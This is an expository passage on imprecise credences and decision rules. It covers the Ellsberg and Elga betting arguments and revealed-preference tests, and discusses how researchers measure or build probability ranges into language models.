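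An agent that doesn't prefer either of two options may be indifferent between them or may be unable to rank them. We can tell these apart by improving one option slightly. Suppose an agent values every dollar equally and has no preference between $45 and a ticket that pays $100 if it rains. If it is indifferent, its credence in rain is 0.45, and it should prefer $46 to the ticket. If its credence is instead the range from 0.3 to 0.6, it will still have no preference, because the ticket is worth $30 at the bottom of that range and $60 at the top.

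We can also measure the range by increasing the improvement. This agent starts to prefer the cash when we offer more than $60, and the ticket when we offer less than $30. The test answers the behaviorist objection that choices can never distinguish indifference from indecision, although it needs several choices.

Some patterns of choice are evidence of imprecise credences because no single credence function could produce them in an agent that maximizes expected utility. In an example Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961, an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet against red than against blue. For an agent that maximizes expected utility, the first preference implies that it considers red more likely than blue, and the second implies the reverse. An agent whose probability for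 blue ranges from 0 to 2/3 could have both preferences if it judges each bet by its lowest expected value. People may instead suspect that whoever offers a bet on unknown proportions has an advantage over them, and that suspicion is compatible with exact credences.

To predict what an imprecise agent will do, we need to know its decision rule as well as its range of credences. Troffaes considers a coin whose probability of heads is between 0.28 and 0.70. One option pays 2.35 for certain, another pays 4 on tails and nothing on heads, and a third pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails. The certain payment is never the best option, because the bet on tails is worth more when the probability of heads is below 0.4 and the third option is worth more when it is higher. Levi's rule excludes the certain payment because it allows only options that are best on at least one probability in the range, but an agent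 that maximizes its lowest expected value will choose the certain payment.

### Giving up a certain gain

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that no perfectly rational agent has imprecise credences. Suppose an agent who cares only about money has a credence in rain that ranges from 0.1 to 0.8. It knows that it will be offered two bets, one after the other:

- Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't.
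- Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't.

An agent with an exact credence should accept A if that credence is below 0.6 and B if it is above 0.4, so it will accept at least one. The imprecise agent's range runs from below 0.4 to above 0.6, so it seems free to refuse each bet. But if it refuses both, it gives up the $5 it would be guaranteed by accepting both.

Elga considers several ways to avoid this. The agent could bet as if its credence were the midpoint, 0.45, but then it would value a $100 ticket on rain at exactly $45, and imprecision would make no difference to its choices. It could narrow its range to 0.6 to 0.8 after refusing A, and would then have to accept B. But by the same rule, someone who puts on a rain poncho would have to become more confident of rain without any new evidence. The agent could also plan to accept B after refusing A, but Elga objects that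 B has the same consequences whether or not the agent was offered A earlier, so an agent that cares only about money has no reason to treat the two situations differently.

Jake Chandler, and separately Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich, replied that some rules for imprecise agents forbid refusing both bets, and Elga acknowledged this in an erratum. For instance, an agent could look ahead and maximize its lowest expected total. If it accepts A, then accepting B guarantees $5, whereas the expected value of A alone could be as low as −$5. If it refuses A, it will also refuse B and get nothing. It therefore accepts both. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele object that the rule these critics favor has implausible results in other cases, and they defend rules that permit refusing both bets. Sud (2013), in *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences*, also finds a rule that solves Elga's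 puzzle, but then constructs a harder puzzle. Sarah Moss argues in *Credal Dilemmas* (2014) that our conflicting intuitions about such sequences of bets are evidence for imprecise credences.

An interpreter doesn't have to settle this dispute, because a real agent could have imprecise credences even if a perfectly rational one couldn't. If a model refused both bets, imprecision would be one explanation. Another is that the model has a credence of 0.5 but dislikes betting enough to turn down an expected gain of $2.50 on each bet. We could test which explanation is right by offering the same bets on a coin the model knows is fair. A model that dislikes betting should refuse those too, while one with an imprecise credence in rain should accept them.

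### What a finite set of purchases can show

Economists have exact tests for the limited data available to an interpreter. Suppose we give an agent a budget, let it buy goods, and repeat this at different prices. If it buys one bundle when it could have afforded another, it reveals that it likes the first at least as much. Sydney Afriat's theorem, in the form that Andrews applies to models, states that some utility function explains all the purchases if and only if they satisfy the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference. An agent violates the axiom if it reveals, directly or through a chain of choices, that it likes x at least as much as y, but also buys y when x would have cost less.

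For example, a model with $10 buys two apples and four pears when apples cost $1 and pears cost $2. When the prices are reversed, it buys four apples and two pears. Each time, the other bundle would have cost only $8, so no utility function that always increases with more fruit can explain both purchases. A common measure of such violations is how far the budgets must shrink before the contradiction disappears. Here they must shrink to 80% of their size, so the model scores 0.8 out of 1.

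In 2023, Chen and colleagues reported that GPT-3.5's choices about risk, time, sharing and food had average consistency scores above 0.997, higher than people's scores in similar experiments. Andrews notes that their tests used two goods and relatively few budgets, which gives a model fewer chances to contradict itself. Even a perfect score wouldn't determine the model's utilities, because many utility functions can explain the same finite set of choices.

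Echenique and Saito's condition extends the idea to credences. We list pairs of purchases, from the same round or different ones, in which the first purchase was larger than the second. Each state must appear as often among the larger purchases as among the smaller ones, and so must each round. For each pair, we divide the price per claim in the larger purchase by the price per claim in the smaller one. The condition requires that the product of these ratios be at most 1 for every such list.

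In the earlier example, the model bought more rain claims when rain cost 60 cents and dry cost 40, then more dry claims when both cost 50. The product is (0.6/0.4) × (0.5/0.5) = 1.5, so the model fails the test. When the second prices were instead 80 cents for rain and 20 for dry, the product was (0.6/0.4) × (0.2/0.8) = 0.375, and any credence in rain from 0.6 to 0.8 fitted the choices. If the model then bought more rain claims when rain cost 70 cents and dry cost 30, the range would shrink to 0.7 to 0.8.

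Andrews also proposes a graded score, which ignores small differences between purchases. Suppose the model in the failed test had bought 60 rain claims and 40 dry ones, then 45 rain claims and 50 dry ones. Pairing the 60 rain claims with the 45, and the 50 dry claims with the 40, gives a product of (0.6/0.5) × (0.5/0.4) = 1.5. The contradictions disappear only when we ignore every pair in which the smaller purchase is at least 80% of the larger, so the score is 0.8.

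A model that passes may still have a range of possible credences, but the small number of rounds could fully explain that range. A failure could be evidence of imprecise credences if the purchases fit an agent that judges options by their lowest expected value. Researchers have run such tests on people's investment choices, and Andrews suggests adapting them to language models.

### Refusals, ties and variation in language models

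When a language model won't choose, it may be undecided or following training that discourages it from betting or from ranking people. A model may also give a definite answer without having a settled preference. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models a set of preferences that left two bundles unranked and asked which was better. Two models almost never gave the correct answer, "can't decide", although they correctly answered every matching question that had a definite answer. If models overlook gaps in the preferences they are given, they may also fail to report gaps in their own.

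Apparent ties are also ambiguous. If a model picks the same letter when the order of two options is swapped, Mazeika and colleagues count it as indifferent between them, but it may be undecided.

The small-improvement test could show which, but it needs adjustment for a model whose choices vary. Suppose a model picks $46 over $45 in 98% of runs, and picks $45 over the rain ticket in half of them. If each option has one utility and the same amount of noise, the model should pick $46 over the ticket at least 98% of the time. This condition is called strong stochastic transitivity. If the model couldn't rank the cash and the ticket, we would expect a result close to 50%, which would violate the condition.

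*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested this condition on seven models. The models compared jokes, the sizes of US cities, the half-lives of isotopes, and people whom a runaway car might hit. In nearly every combination of model and task, the violations were too large for noise around one ordering to explain, even with a fixed prompt and option order. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favored sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. However, the test assumes equal noise for every item. The model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted lets the noise differ between items, so it can allow some of these violations.

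Chawla and colleagues suggest that each answer comes from one of several consistent orderings, chosen at random. This mixture often predicted new choices better than a single ordering did. The effective number of orderings was highest, at 4.89, for DeepSeek-R1 14B on the car dilemmas. But in eight of the 28 combinations it was 1.00, so a mixture doesn't explain the violations in those cases.

A mixture of orderings resembles Joyce's committee, but it gives each ordering a probability and so predicts how often the model will pick each option. The committee's members have no such weights, and when they disagree, the committee doesn't determine a choice. Chawla and colleagues also count a refusal to choose as a random pick, so their method can't distinguish indecision from a tie.

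For similar reasons, a spread of stated probabilities doesn't by itself show that a model has an imprecise credence. Suppose a model gives rain probabilities between 0.3 and 0.6 over 25 runs. It may have an exact credence of 0.45 that it reports with some noise. Lowering the sampling temperature would shrink the spread without giving the model any evidence about rain. A model could also say 0.5 every time about a coin of unknown bias, even though an imprecise credence is arguably more appropriate for that coin than for one that has landed heads in half of many tosses.

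How the model bets and learns would be better evidence that its credence is a range. If its credence in rain runs from 0.3 to 0.6, it should decline to buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if it rains at a price of 0.45. It should decline at any sampling temperature, while still accepting good bets on events with known chances. New evidence should also move the whole range by Bayes' rule. For example, evidence that is four times as likely if it is going to rain as if it isn't should change a range of 0.2 to 0.8 into one of 0.5 to about 0.94.

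### Asking for ranges and building them in

Researchers have begun to give models explicit ranges of probability. Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, trained five adapters (small sets of extra weights) on the same data with different settings. The lowest and highest probabilities that the five resulting versions of the model assign to an answer are its lower and upper probabilities. The system commits to an answer only if its lower probability exceeds the upper probability of every alternative. If the versions assign one answer probabilities from 0.5 to 0.8 and its only rival probabilities from 0.2 to 0.5, the system won't commit, even though the average favors the first answer.

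On multiple-choice questions, the system committed to an answer 73% to 91% of the time and was right in 89% to 98% of those cases. On open questions about a passage, it committed 31% to 48% of the time, but only 4% to 8% when the researchers replaced the passage with a wrong one. The range therefore responds to missing evidence, as an imprecise credence should. But it measures disagreement among five versions of a model, and adding a sixth could widen it but not narrow it. All five share the original weights, so they can all make the same mistake.

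Manchingal and colleagues report that Yang and colleagues (2026) instead prompted models to state lower and upper probabilities. Training models to do this honestly is hard because the usual incentive doesn't work. A proper scoring rule rewards a forecaster for honestly reporting an exact credence, but Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016), in *Scoring Imprecise Credences*, use an impossibility theorem by Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane to argue that no strictly proper rule exists for imprecise credences. If a forecaster's credence in rain runs from 0.6 to 0.8, the report with the best expected score may depend on which probability in that range is used to calculate it.

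Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, avoid this problem by considering how the person using the forecast turns a range into a decision, such as by averaging it or preparing for the worst case. If the forecaster knows which rule that person will use, it can report only the number the rule would produce and get the same score. Singh and colleagues therefore choose the rule at random and tell the forecaster only how likely each rule is. They prove that, with a suitable score, the forecaster then does best by reporting its whole range. A developer could in principle train a language model with such a score, but we would still have to check the model's reported ranges against the bets it accepts and refuses.
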